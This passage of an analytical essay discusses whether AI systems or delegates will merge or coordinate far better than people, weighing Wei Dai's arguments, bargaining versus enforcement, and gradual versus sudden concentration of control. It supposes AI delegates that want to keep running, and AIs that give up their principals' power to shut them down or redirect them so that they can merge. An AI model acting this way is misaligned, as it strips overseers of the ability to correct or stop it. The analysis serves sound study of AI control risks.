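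Delegates mostly avoid this difficulty if they want only what their principals want. A thousand copies of Ana's delegate would all want Ana to do well, so they would not quarrel over which of them is "me". The difficulty returns if a delegate also wants to keep running itself, because a full merger would end that delegate.

### Will AIs merge anyway?

Dai was more confident about merging in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). He thought AIs would likely coordinate much more easily and on a larger scale than people can, for example by combining their utility functions. He was responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees mostly need their hosts to respect property rights, and Hanson hoped that robots would keep the peace with people under the same laws they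 used among themselves. Dai replied that merged AIs would need no laws among themselves, so trying to preserve human law as a way to keep that peace would probably be futile.

He also inferred that an AI that lets a person shut it down or change it seemingly cannot merge with one that doesn't, or with one that obeys someone else. Keeping AIs controllable may therefore make them less competitive. Ana's exit right is this power to stop or redirect her delegate, and she would have to give it up to reach the fourth grade. If other principals gained by giving it up, she would be under pressure to do the same.

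The argument doesn't depend on AIs having explicit utility functions to combine. Critics say advanced AIs may have none, because their goals could be spread through a neural network. Even so, designers can explore many more kinds of minds than evolution did, some of these will coordinate better than people do, and competition will favour them. This makes easy coordination plausible in the long run, but doesn't show when it would happen or that it would take the form of a merger.

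Another view is that AIs will find it easy to enforce agreements but hard to bargain over them. Two AIs could build a successor at a site they both watch and gradually hand over their resources to it. Other methods, such as reading each other's source code, would make roughly the same agreements possible. But the AIs would still have to choose an agreement, and nobody has found a generally accepted way to pick a fair one or to distinguish hard bargaining from extortion. If this view is right, joint keys and attestation solve the easier half of the problem. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem supports this view, since Ana and Ben lose at least 16% of their possible gains even when a perfect intermediary enforces the result.

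Human experience offers some evidence for the opposite ranking. Large companies lose a great deal to shirking and internal politics because nobody can enforce an agreement to stop. For a sharper example, suppose Countries A and B are considering war, and both know that A would win with probability 0.9 and that fighting would cost each of them a trillion dollars. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die to decide the outcome at the same odds. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway, so B's chance of being conquered would rise to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. B would not agree to the die unless something bound A to the result.

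The two problems can also be hard to separate. In another of Dai's cases from 2008, one AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, and the other wants at least 60% turned into staples. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal had a slightly better chance of success, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss before they build the successor. Cleve's theorem need not prevent this, because each AI wants its own side to win and the two can agree that quitting counts as losing. But the loser still has to hand over its assets, so the bargain depends on enforcement.

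A third view is that coordination will improve gradually. Present AIs cannot merge, and future ones will differ in how well they coordinate and with whom. On this view, people will hand over control to AIs that coordinate only somewhat better than people do, long before AIs could act as one. Control would become concentrated slowly, and people could notice the harm and respond. Law would also stay useful for longer than Dai expects, because even powerful agents usually do better by working within a legal system than by fighting. One objection is that gradual progress can still end in a merger.

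The four grades fit this third view fairly well, since delegates could adopt a single deal or a joint key long before anyone could verify a successor. But steady technical progress might produce sudden jumps in how much they can safely merge. In Stephenson and colleagues' formula, for instance, the largest safe value rises steeply with each independent enclave.
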